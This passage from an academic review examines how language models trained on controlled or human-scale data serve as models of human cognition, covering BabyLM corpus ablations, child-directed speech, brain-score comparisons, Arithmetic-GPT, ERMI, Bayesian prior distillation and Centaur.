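The evidence only partly supports the conclusion of Wilcox and colleagues that models with fewer parameters and less training data suit this research best. As models get larger, their fit to reading times first improves and then worsens, but even the small models in these comparisons, such as the smallest GPT-2, were trained on far more text than any person reads. The best amount of training text for predicting reading times could still be well above 100 million words.

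Choosing a model because it fits reading times also creates a logical problem. Cotterell proves that for almost any pattern of reading difficulty, there is some language model whose surprisal matches it. For example, if three words could come next and their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3, a model can assign each word a probability proportional to e raised to minus its difficulty. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are one unit apart, like the difficulties. Surprisal theory therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies a language model for reasons that don't depend on the reading times.

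A limit based on human experience could be one such reason, because researchers can estimate how much language people hear without having to time anyone's reading, but it would not be enough by itself. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that language models of every size underestimate how much people slow down at "garden-path" sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Fine-tuning on the reading times can correct this, but Cotterell points out that the fine-tuned models still miss effects that psychologists attribute to limited memory. A smaller training corpus would not impose that memory limit either.

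### Removing a construction from the corpus

A corpus of 100 million words is small enough to search thoroughly and edit. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) used one such corpus, BabyLM, to study phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". They are also rare, with 2,448 in the corpus's 11.5 million utterances.

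The researchers trained one model on the whole corpus and another on a version without these phrases, adding other text from the corpus so that both read the same amount. They tested both on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. In each, the model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions:

- "a five beautiful days"
- "beautiful five days"
- "a five days"
- "a beautiful days"

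An item counted as correct only if the model preferred the right phrase all four times, so guessing would score 6.25%. The researchers also adjusted the scores for how common the individual words were.

The model trained on the whole corpus scored about 70%, and the one trained without any such phrase scored 47%. If the four comparisons were independent, these scores would correspond to about 91% and 83% on each comparison. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 83% on the full test. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

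Misra and Mahowald tested whether networks would learn any word order about as easily by replacing the phrases with an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". The resulting model scored 37% on the order it had seen and about 43% on the correct English order, which it had not seen. Something else in the corpus evidently favoured the correct order.

The researchers looked for that source by removing more text. Removing both phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way" made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Both treat a plural amount as a single thing, as "a beautiful five days" does. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look more like the unseen phrases.

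A cruder pattern also had a large effect. In the corpus, "a" comes before an adjective nearly 15 times as often as before a number. When the researchers evened this out, the model gave the unseen phrases much lower probabilities. Its predictions had therefore depended partly on "a beautiful" being more common than "a five". Deleting the same amount of text at random did less damage, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the losses.

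This undermines one argument that grammar is innate. A person who accepts "a beautiful five days" without having heard such a phrase need not have been born with a rule for it, because more common phrases contain useful evidence. Misra and Mahowald call their result an existence proof. It covers one English construction and tests only its form, not whether the model understands it. The drop from 70% to 47% also shows that a few thousand direct examples helped a great deal.

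Indirect evidence seems to help models less with expressions whose words are fixed. Nobody can work out what "keep your nose clean" means from related phrases, for example. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested eight models from the 2024 challenge. When they hid one noun in phrases like "day after day" that were absent from the best model's training data, that model gave the right noun an average probability of 81%. But the same model could barely tell figurative uses of idioms from literal ones, scoring 55 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 69 for a large version of RoBERTa.

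### Does it help to talk to a model like a child?

Adults in many cultures speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences, and some psychologists think this helps children learn words. Restricting a child to one kind of language to test this would be unethical, but researchers can restrict a model's training data. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 on four equal-sized corpora of about 10 million tokens each: speech to children, conversations between adults, written texts from the British National Corpus (mostly books and periodicals), and Wikipedia.

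To measure what the models had learned about verbs, the researchers took sentences held out from training and swapped the main verb for another of similar frequency. A model should score "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" higher than the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". Each corpus supplied 140,000 such pairs for testing the models trained on it.

The models trained on speech to children chose the right verb 92.9% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words within every training sentence, accuracy fell by 13 points. The drop was 3.2 points larger for models trained on the written texts and 1.2 points larger for those trained on Wikipedia. For adult conversation, it was not significantly different from the drop for speech to children. Speech to children therefore had only a small advantage in this test, and adult conversation had a similar one.

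Padovani and colleagues also conclude that word order matters more for verbs than which words surround them, because replacing those words did less harm than shuffling. The comparison is uneven because shuffling can move any word in a sentence, while the replacement changed only about 10% of the words in child-directed speech and 26% in Wikipedia. The test sentences were also unusually long for child-directed speech, with at least 10 tokens each, whereas the average sentence in that corpus has fewer than five words.

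Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. The transcripts come from videos recorded from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained one model per family and another on all 20 families together, then tested the models on simple vocabulary. Random guessing would score 50% on both of the tests below.

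| Training data (GPT-2, small version) | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most data | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar improved with more data, but their world knowledge stayed at chance. Even the full dataset contains fewer words than one child hears in a year, so these failures are weak evidence about what a network could learn from a child's whole experience. Still, the probabilities the models gave individual words correlated with children's learning of those words. Some of that correlation is expected, since both children and models get more practice with common words.

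### English, computer code and the brain

A controlled corpus can also help explain why language models' internal activity predicts brain activity. Models trained on computer code predict it too, so the match might come from learning any structured sequence. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of the same small network, five on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. Parra then used regression to predict people's brain responses to language from each network's activity.

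The scores are correlations between predicted and actual responses on held-out data:

| Brain dataset | Untrained networks | Trained on code | Trained on English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, reading (brain scans) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute, reading (brain scans) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank, listening to stories (brain scans) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko, reading (electrodes) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

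Training on English gave a clear advantage over training on code on the first two datasets and none on the others. Models trained on code scored barely better than an untrained network, so their positive scores came mostly from the network's design and the fitted regression. The effect of training should therefore be measured against an untrained network, as with Arithmetic-GPT.

It is harder to say which parts of what the English-trained networks learned mattered. Parra replaced every noun, verb and other content word in the stories with an invented word, and the match on the Pereira data did not fall. Shuffling the word order did not detectably lower it either. These extra tests used only three networks per condition and could have missed a small effect. But shuffling had a large effect on Padovani and colleagues' verb test. A brain score that hardly changes when the words are shuffled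 is weak evidence that a network processes sentences as people do.

These networks also processed about 500 million tokens each, well above human scale. The study isolates the effect of the kind of text but does not test the effect of a realistic amount.

### Objections to human-scale corpora

How well a model learns from little data depends heavily on its design. In the 2023 challenge, the winner scored 10 points higher on BLiMP than the OPT baseline trained on the same 100 million words. Giving the winner's design ten times as much text raised its score by only 5 points. A small model may therefore fail to learn something because its network is unsuitable, even when the text is sufficient. Experiments can separate the effects of text and network by keeping the network fixed and changing only the corpus, as Misra and Mahowald did. The results still apply only to that kind of network, since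 other designs might depend on different parts of the text.

Most participants in psychology experiments are adults, whose years of reading and studying have also taught them things that children don't learn from the language they hear. The small models' trouble with idioms and world knowledge suggests that a model trained on a childhood's worth of words could not stand in for these adults. The objection is weaker for grammar, because children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, according to research cited in Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. "Human-scale" is only a rough limit, since that paper estimates a five-year-old's experience at about 50 million words, while the yearly rates that Wilcox and colleagues use would give 15 to 35 million.

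Children also see what people are talking about, act on it and get replies, while most of these models receive only text. Researchers have begun to collect the missing information, as in *The BabyView dataset* (2024), which supplied the family recordings, but networks don't yet use it well. In 2023, BabyLM entrants could add images, sound or other data to their 100 million words, and models that used such data tended to do worse than models trained on 10 million words of text alone. The lack of sight and conversation matters mostly when a model fails, because learning a rule without them is more impressive.

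The most basic objection is that a child may not learn the way a network does, even if both end up with the same rule. Wilcox and colleagues concede this, and say that a successful model shows only what is learnable in principle. One large difference is repetition. A child hears a conversation only once, whereas BabyLM entrants may make up to 10 passes through the corpus, a limit introduced in 2025. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers did not justify treating the two as equivalent.

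### Grammar that small models still fail to learn

A September 2026 review by Bazin and colleagues compares the best models from the first three challenges and several related studies. None of the models consistently reached human level on any grammar test. The highest BLiMP scores were 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million.

Scores were much lower on the sentences that linguists use to argue for innate knowledge. On a recent test of such sentences, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It hardly beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Other small models did little better than chance on sentences such as "Which letter did you burn without reading?", in which "letter" is the object of both verbs.

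This qualifies an earlier, more hopeful result from Wilcox and colleagues, who found that models did as well on the parts of BLiMP that bear on the innateness debate as on the rest. The newer tests are better evidence because BLiMP mostly covers core grammar, while the argument for innate knowledge rests on rarer sentences.

Bazin and colleagues go too far in some of their other conclusions. They write that consistently high scores still require inhuman amounts of data, but Llama 2 and RoBERTa also fell short of 90% on BLiMP, and Llama 2 did slightly worse than the best small models. They also say that language models, including the 2023 winner of the 10-million-word track, systematically prefer superficial rules to grammatical ones. But Wilcox and colleagues give that model a score of 0.29, which indicates a preference for grammatical rules.

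Their objection to the corpora is stronger. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic corpus contains. Transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the training text for the 2024 winner but all of it in some other studies, and one 2025 winner was trained on no child-directed speech. These differences had no consistent effect on test scores. GPT-2, for example, scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations or of Wikipedia.

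Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and networks learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's kind of input. This conclusion holds only if children need such input, which is disputed. Tsimane adults in Bolivia rarely speak directly to small children, who still learn to talk. BLiMP may also be the wrong test, because many of its words are unusual in speech to children.

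Their main conclusion, that BabyLM has not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, is well supported. Small networks can learn much of English grammar and at least one rare construction without built-in rules. But none of the networks reviewed has reliably learned to form the question about the barking dog from as many words as a child hears. That does not show that children are born knowing the rule, because a different network might learn it from the same text.

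## What targeted pretraining gives up

Researchers who choose a model's training data can trace its behaviour to particular parts of that data, but a model trained on narrow data handles few tasks. Centaur will produce a prediction for any experiment that someone can write as text, while Arithmetic-GPT covers only gambles and delayed payments.

It is hard to make a model both versatile and easy to explain. Each new kind of text in a corpus may let the model handle more tasks, but it also adds another possible explanation for its behavior. Retraining the model to check which explanation is right also becomes more expensive as the corpus grows. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up the versatility of general models.

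### What an equation leaves out

Suppose an experimenter tells participants that they need 3 points to win a prize. Almost everyone would then prefer 3 points for certain to an 80% chance of 4. Arithmetic-GPT can't use that information, because the equation a researcher writes for it would still be 0.8\*4-1\*3.

The equations also don't account for experience. In choices13k, each participant worked on 16 problems with feedback and only four without, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. After a choice with feedback, the screen showed what the participant had won and what the other option would have paid. Zhu and colleagues left the trials with feedback out of their main analysis.

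Sometimes there are no numbers to put into an equation. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studied 1,000 pairs of gambles that a language model had rewritten without exact payoffs or probabilities. In one pair, the first option paid 1 for sure, and the second paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. Anyone who knew these numbers should take the second, which always pays more. But participants read only that the first was appealing for its consistency and that the second suited risk-takers, so choosing the first was reasonable.

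GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 900 of the problems, predicted the share of people choosing each option in the other 100 with a mean squared error of 0.0121, so it was typically off by about 11 percentage points. Because only about 31 people answered each problem, chance alone would produce an error of up to 0.008. The researchers also had a language model pick out the features that matter in BEAST, the psychological theory of gambling, and predicted choices from those with an error of 0.0395, or about 20 points. The features were crude, so the result is weak evidence about whether the theory is right. On gambles with exact numbers, a method based on BEAST still did better than fine-tuned GPT-4o.

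Writing a gamble as an equation also assumes something about how people choose. The product 0.8\*4 omits the 20% chance of getting nothing, because a zero does not change the expected value. Someone who judges gambles by their worst outcome would compare that zero with the 3 sure points. A psychologist who thought people chose this way would write different training data. Arithmetic-GPT's good fit does not rule out that people choose this way, since the regression on its embeddings could use the 0.8 to recover the risk of getting nothing.

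### Which abilities come with a calculation

Zhu and colleagues call their approach "easily generalizable" to other tasks that rely mainly on language, and elsewhere suggest applying it to probability judgement, belief updating and social choice. How easily it generalizes depends on whether anyone knows what a rational person would calculate in a given task.

For belief updating, the calculation is Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is

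(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

A program could generate a million such equations. The researchers would need to train a new model, because Arithmetic-GPT's training equations contained no division, but the method would be the same.

Targeted pretraining is harder to apply to social choices. If someone offers you $2 out of $10 and neither of you gets anything unless you accept, the rational answer depends on how much you care about fairness, which is often what the experiment is meant to measure. The rational answer for delayed payments also depends on a preference, but a single discount factor can represent it, and Zhu and colleagues fixed its value. Psychologists do not agree on an equivalent formula for fairness, and many other abilities, such as judging whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, have no known formula.

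Researchers who study grammar don't need a formula, because they can train a model on recorded speech. But recordings are of little use for studying how people learn a new relationship, such as the one between study time and test scores. Bayes' rule specifies how to learn from each example, but someone must first specify which relationships are common in the world, and nobody has a good record of those.

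### Letting a language model write the tasks

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a general language model to fill this gap. They asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, for pairs of quantities that might be related, such as calorie intake and weight. They then asked it for 20 data points for each pair, such as 2,300 calories and a weight of 152. This gave them about 10,000 small learning tasks.

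The researchers kept only the numbers, rescaled them and used them to train a separate small network. For each pair, the network had to predict the second value y from the first value x and all the earlier pairs. Training minimised the sum of

−log p(yₜ | x₁ … xₜ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is a form of meta-learning, in which practising on many tasks makes a network better at learning new ones. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it learns a new task only from the examples in its input. In theory, its guesses approximate the best that someone could make if they expected tasks like those it practised on. The researchers therefore got an approximately rational learner without writing down what the world is like. They call it ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

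The researchers compared ERMI with people in 15 experiments on learning relationships, learning categories and choosing between options. In one experiment, 177 people drew curves through 24 scatter plots. For a baseline, the researchers trained a similar network on relationships generated from an earlier theory's hand-written assumptions. ERMI's error in predicting the drawings was about a third lower than the baseline's when the dots filled the plot, and nearly half the baseline's when people had to continue the curve beyond the dots. This is strong evidence for the method, because the researchers fitted nothing to the drawings.

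The results for categories are weaker. In a classic experiment, people sort eight objects that differ in size, colour and shape into two groups. In type 1, a single feature decides the group. Type 2 depends on a combination of two features, types 3 to 5 have a rule with exceptions, and type 6 requires memorising every object. The table gives the average error rates:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
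|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Network trained on hand-written tasks | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |

Jagadish and colleagues write that the types are difficult for ERMI in the same order as for people. By these averages, the order matches only for the easiest and hardest types. People made about half as many errors on type 2 as on types 3 to 5, and ERMI did not show this advantage. The hand-written tasks were also a weak baseline, because a straight boundary could always separate their two groups, which is impossible in type 2.

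In a later version of this experiment, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 43% of participants and an older Bayesian model was best for 41%, which is effectively a tie. ERMI did much better in two experiments in which people guessed which of two aliens would win a contest, where it was the best model for an estimated 73% and 63% of participants.

The ERMI procedure works for three kinds of task, but the researchers trained separate networks for each. None of these networks can read instructions, and someone still has to code each object as numbers.

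### Does the undisclosed corpus come back?

Outsiders do not know what text Claude 2 was trained on, so ERMI may seem to bring back the problem that targeted pretraining was meant to solve. The prompts make this worse because they begin "I am a psychologist who wants to run a function learning experiment", and psychologists have been running such experiments since the 1960s. About 75% of the relationships Claude produced were straight lines, mostly rising ones, which people also find easiest to learn. Claude may have been reproducing the materials of psychology experiments, or what people believe about the world. Either way, ERMI could share people's biases because its training tasks already contained them. Jagadish and colleagues themselves suggest that human limits may be embedded in the data.

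The researchers call the generated values "ground truth", but nobody measured them. To check that the tasks were realistic, they compared them with 60 real datasets for predicting quantities and 28 for predicting categories, and found similar patterns. This check is useful, but they reduced each real dataset to its most predictive features. Collections of such datasets also exist mainly to test algorithms, so they may not resemble what people meet in daily life. For tasks that involve choosing between options, the researchers compared the tasks Claude generated only with other tasks from Claude.

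Generating the tasks with Claude 2 brings its training corpus back only in part, however. When the researchers ran Claude 2 through the category experiment, it did not show the human pattern of difficulty, so ERMI can't simply have copied Claude's behaviour as a participant. The researchers also published their data, so anyone can remove the rising lines, for example, and retrain the network. The claim that these tasks are enough to produce some human-like learning therefore doesn't depend on where Claude got them, but the claim that people learn this way because the world has the same structure as the tasks does. Researchers could test the second claim by removing the psychologist from the prompt, or by generating the tasks with Olmo, whose corpus they could search.

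### Passing on the assumptions of a Bayesian model

Researchers can also specify the assumptions themselves. A Bayesian model begins with a prior, which gives each possible answer a probability before any data arrive. A good prior lets the model learn from a few examples, but the calculations become unmanageable with large amounts of natural data. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a neural network such a prior while avoiding these calculations.

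The researchers first wrote a program that generates artificial languages from a few building blocks, such as repetition. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program generates languages with short definitions more often, and this bias toward simplicity is the prior. The researchers then sampled 25,000 languages. For each one, they trained a copy of the network on some strings and tested it on others. They used the errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster.

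They tested the network on 56 languages held out from this training. It learned nearly as well as the Bayesian learner in Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* (2022) from the same number of examples, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many to do as well. The network with this training could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which the Bayesian learner could not handle.

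When the networks learned from all 8.5 million words, the special starting weights hardly improved next-word prediction. They helped more when there was less text, and on sentences that stack up phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without such sentences, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on one grammar test. Targeted pretraining is good for producing this kind of causal evidence. The networks had the same design and learned from the same English, and the clearest gains came where the researchers expected them, based on the building blocks.

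In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network acquired only a favourable starting point, which further training can undo, and not a prior. When they trained it for longer on each new language, it got worse at predicting new strings. They also object that the original score considered only the 25 most common strings in a language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network got a perfect score. But it could predict where a string should end only in strings with up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian learner had found a rule that works for any number.

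A person might also lose count after 38 letters, so this failure does not make the network a bad model of people. But it does weaken the claim to control, because McCoy and Griffiths knew every language the network practised on and still could not ensure that it learned the rules behind them.

### Pretraining on a psychological theory

For gambles, Bourgin and colleagues put a theory of human behaviour into the training data. They used BEAST, which predicts that a person will prefer gamble A to gamble B if

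(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of the expected value, and e is random error. ST comes from outcomes the person imagines, which can be biased in four ways. People may expect the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, attend mainly to whether they win or lose, or try to avoid immediate regret.

The researchers generated about 100,000 gambling problems, used BEAST to predict what people would choose, and pretrained a network on the predictions. They then fine-tuned it on the small human dataset from a 2015 prediction competition. On new problems, the network's typical error was about 7 percentage points (mean squared error 0.0053), compared with about 10 for BEAST (0.0099) and 27 for a network trained only on the human data (0.0739).

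Pretraining helped less as the amount of human data grew. With 1% of the choices13k training data, pretraining cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all of it, the errors were almost identical, 0.00947 and 0.00945.

This network covers gambles with feedback, which the main analysis of Arithmetic-GPT did not. But it can't explain where people's biases come from, because BEAST puts them into the training data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* reports that BEAST's settings were fitted to human choices, so even the artificial data indirectly contain human behaviour. Marantz and Plonsky trained GPT-4o on 20,000 numerical gambles labelled by BEAST before fine-tuning it on gambles described in words, but this left its error about the same.

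The table sets the three methods beside Arithmetic-GPT:

| Work | What the researchers control | What they inherit | What the models cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Every equation | The assumption that people calculate expectations | Numerical gambles and delayed payments |
| Jagadish and colleagues | The prompts, and which generated tasks to use | Whatever Claude 2 learned from undisclosed text | Three kinds of learning and choice, with separate networks |
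| McCoy and Griffiths | The building blocks of the artificial languages | Assumptions about which languages are simple | Artificial languages and some English grammar |
| Bourgin and colleagues | The theory and the artificial gambles | Human choices, through the theory and fine-tuning | Numerical gambles, with or without feedback |

All three methods extend targeted pretraining to new problems, but none of them produces a single model with anything like Centaur's range.

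### Can simple tasks mislead?

Carvalho and Lampinen object to narrow models for a more basic reason. They compare a psychologist who studies only simplified tasks to a doctor who studies the heart only in patients lying at rest. The measurements may be reliable, but they leave out how the heart responds to exertion, which is a large part of what it does.

Carvalho and Lampinen's examples suggest that simplifying a task can change the behaviour. In one study, 10% of people who read about a runaway trolley said they would push someone off a footbridge to save five others, but 65% did so in virtual reality. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials to get 67% of answers right in a standard two-choice task, yet they learned the way through a maze with 63 junctions after finding the reward about ten times. The two mouse tasks differ in many ways, and Carvalho and Lampinen concede that a direct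 comparison of learning rates may not be meaningful. Still, a model built to fit the two-choice task would give a poor idea of what mice can learn.

How well a network generalises can depend on how rich its training data is. In one experiment, two networks learned from the same set of instructions, but one could act in a simulated world while the other only classified screenshots of it. The one that acted handled new combinations of instructions perfectly, and the other did much worse. So if a model trained on simple data fails to generalise, researchers can't tell whether the model or the data is at fault. An ablation of Arithmetic-GPT has the same weakness, because a change that matters for a model trained on short equations might not matter for one trained on richer data.

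This is not an argument for Centaur. Carvalho and Lampinen want models that start from a theory. They reject black-box models trained to reproduce experimental data, except perhaps as tools for designing experiments. Centaur also learned about people from mostly simple experiments, so it may have the same blind spots.

The objection applies only to simple data, and researchers can control complex data too. Carvalho and Lampinen themselves cite Misra and Mahowald's experiments with an edited corpus of natural language. No comparable record exists of the prices, risks and delays that people meet in daily life. Stewart and colleagues' bank transactions cover only the amounts. With a fuller record, researchers could train a model on realistic decisions, then remove one kind of decision at a time from the training data to see which kinds make the model choose as people do.

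## Do these models describe the problem people solve or how they solve it?

Even a model trained on a perfect record of people's decisions could reach the same decisions by different steps. Discussing Arithmetic-GPT, Zhu and colleagues concede that language models "do not directly model human cognitive processes" and are better suited to studying the problems that human cognition has to solve. In Marr's terms, the models offer a computational account, which doesn't specify the mechanism.

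### Explaining behaviour by its goal

This kind of explanation has a long history in psychology. In 1990 John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis. The researcher specifies a person's goal, the environment they pursue it in and the limits on their ability to compute. The researcher then works out what behaviour would best serve the goal and compares it with what people do.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. It needs a good memory for places to find them, and it does better on tests of this memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. The need to find seeds explains why the nutcracker has such a good memory, but not how its brain stores a location.

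Someone who wants to earn as many points as possible should choose an 80% chance of 4 points over 3 sure points. People tend to take the sure points, so a rational analyst has to revise one of the assumptions. Perhaps people value certainty, or distrust stated odds because life rarely provides exact ones, or can't multiply accurately in their heads.

Zhu and colleagues' "realistic" training numbers were a guess about the environment in which people learn. Their ablations gave this guess little support, so the results are better evidence about the calculation people need than about the environment in which they learned it.

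### Two procedures with the same choices

Suppose Ana and Ben choose between gambles that each have a single prize. Ana multiplies the prize by its probability. Ben has a rough sense of how big a prize is and how likely it is, both on a logarithmic scale, and adds the two:

gamble: ln(0.8) + ln(4) ≈ 1.16

sure points: ln(1) + ln(3) ≈ 1.10

Ana and Ben both gamble. They will agree on every choice of this kind, because ln(p × x) = ln(p) + ln(x). A model that perfectly predicts Ana's choices also perfectly predicts Ben's, so no number of such choices could show which of them the model resembles.

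Other evidence could distinguish Ana's method from Ben's. Ana should take longer over 0.79 × 30 than over 0.5 × 100, while Ben should find them about equally easy. A gamble with two prizes would also give Ben trouble, because he would have to combine the prizes before comparing the options.

### Are calculation errors a mechanism?

Zhu and colleagues go beyond the computational level when they suggest that people depart from rational choice mainly by miscalculating. This is a claim about mechanism, because the mistakes people make depend on how they work out the answer, as with the cash registers.

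For Arithmetic-GPT to support this claim, its errors would have to resemble people's, and there is no obvious reason why they should. The network writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back to correct it, while a person might round 0.79 × 30 to 0.8 × 30 and stop there. The trained network also makes few errors. Researchers could give people and the network the same calculations and compare their wrong answers. They could also tell participants the expected value of each option, which should weaken any bias that comes from miscalculation.

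Zhu and colleagues cite work by the economists Enke, Graeber and Oprea, who found that the difficulty of discounting influences choices even when no payment is delayed. Some apparent impatience may therefore come from difficulty with the calculation, but people and the network don't necessarily have the same difficulty.

### Do the model and the person face the same problem?

A computational account of people also needs a model that solves the same problem they do. McCoy and colleagues argue that a language model's problem is to predict the next word of internet text using a neural network. They apply Anderson's scheme to the model, treating the training task as its goal, the training text as its environment, and the network's design as its limits.

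They predicted from this that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One such task was decoding a simple cipher by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It was also much more reliable at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

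Later models are far more accurate, but the pattern can persist. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones. They conclude that one has to consider every kind of training a model has had, not just next-word prediction.

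People are sensitive to likelihood too. Many who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" take it to mean that the daughter got the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in people on tasks like the cipher, but they did not test people. They advise working out what a model is like, given its training, before asking where it resembles people. Tests designed for people tend to expose the mistakes people make and miss those only a model would make.

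The models of human choice also solve a different problem from the people they model. Arithmetic-GPT does a calculation that a rational chooser would do, but it never has to choose anything. Centaur learned to predict which key a participant would press, as a psychologist might, while the participant was trying to earn points. Perfect predictions would reproduce people's habits and lapses of attention, which nobody in the experiment was trying to produce. Models trained on a human-scale amount of language more plausibly share a problem with people, since readers seem to anticipate words, although readers also have to understand what they read.

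### Using a predictive model to correct a theory

Orr and colleagues consider it a category error to treat Centaur as a theory of cognition. A psychologist can still use such a model to look for a better theory. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) worked out a method for this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*.

Psychologists often improve a theory by looking at its largest errors. In a very large dataset this can mislead them, because many of the largest errors are noise. If f is the true pattern of behaviour, g the theory's prediction and y the data, then on average

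(y − g)² = (f − g)² + noise variance

Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a neural network on the data and compare the theory's predictions with the network's. The network makes errors too, but with enough data they become smaller than the noise. The largest gaps between the two sets of predictions then show where behaviour is predictable but the theory gets it wrong.

They tried this on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. Their theory's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% chose to kill the humans. Chance can't produce a gap that large with 649 answers, so something probably went wrong with the data. The neural network predicted 17% for this dilemma. A psychologist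 who trusted the raw data would have revised the theory to fit what was probably a data error.

Their theory gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side, and applied penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Comparing the theory with the network showed that the theory failed when a human crossing illegally faced an animal crossing legally. In the theory, the two penalties together outweighed the human's extra value, but most people saved the human. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, then repeated the process three times.

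| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, after four rounds of revision | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The revised theory was only slightly more accurate than the original, but it matched the network's accuracy, and each of its terms has a plain meaning. One revision was an exception for criminals, whom people protected less than other humans. The researchers then tested three of their findings in new, preregistered experiments. In all 18 comparisons, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals less often than other people. A second finding, that people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them, held up in three of the four cases where the researchers expected an effect.

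These experiments show that people respond to the features in the revised theory, but not what steps they take to decide. Someone might add up all the values and penalties, or check first whether one side is human and stop there. If people stop early, they should decide faster when a human faces an animal, and adding more characters should hardly slow them down.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet see the proper use of models like Centaur as evaluating theories rather than serving as theories themselves. A model that predicts well can show, choice by choice, how much a theory could improve. They cite a study in which a network trained on 82.8 million moves in the board game 4-in-a-row exposed systematic failures in a theory of how people plan.

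### Centaur's case study

Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of decisions to train their network. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur could replace such a network in experiments much too small to train one. They demonstrated this on a study in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product good (1) or bad (0), and participants knew the experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

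First they asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into equations and scored it by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × (total negative log-likelihood) + 2 × (number of adjustable parameters)

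Lower is better. The strategy scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

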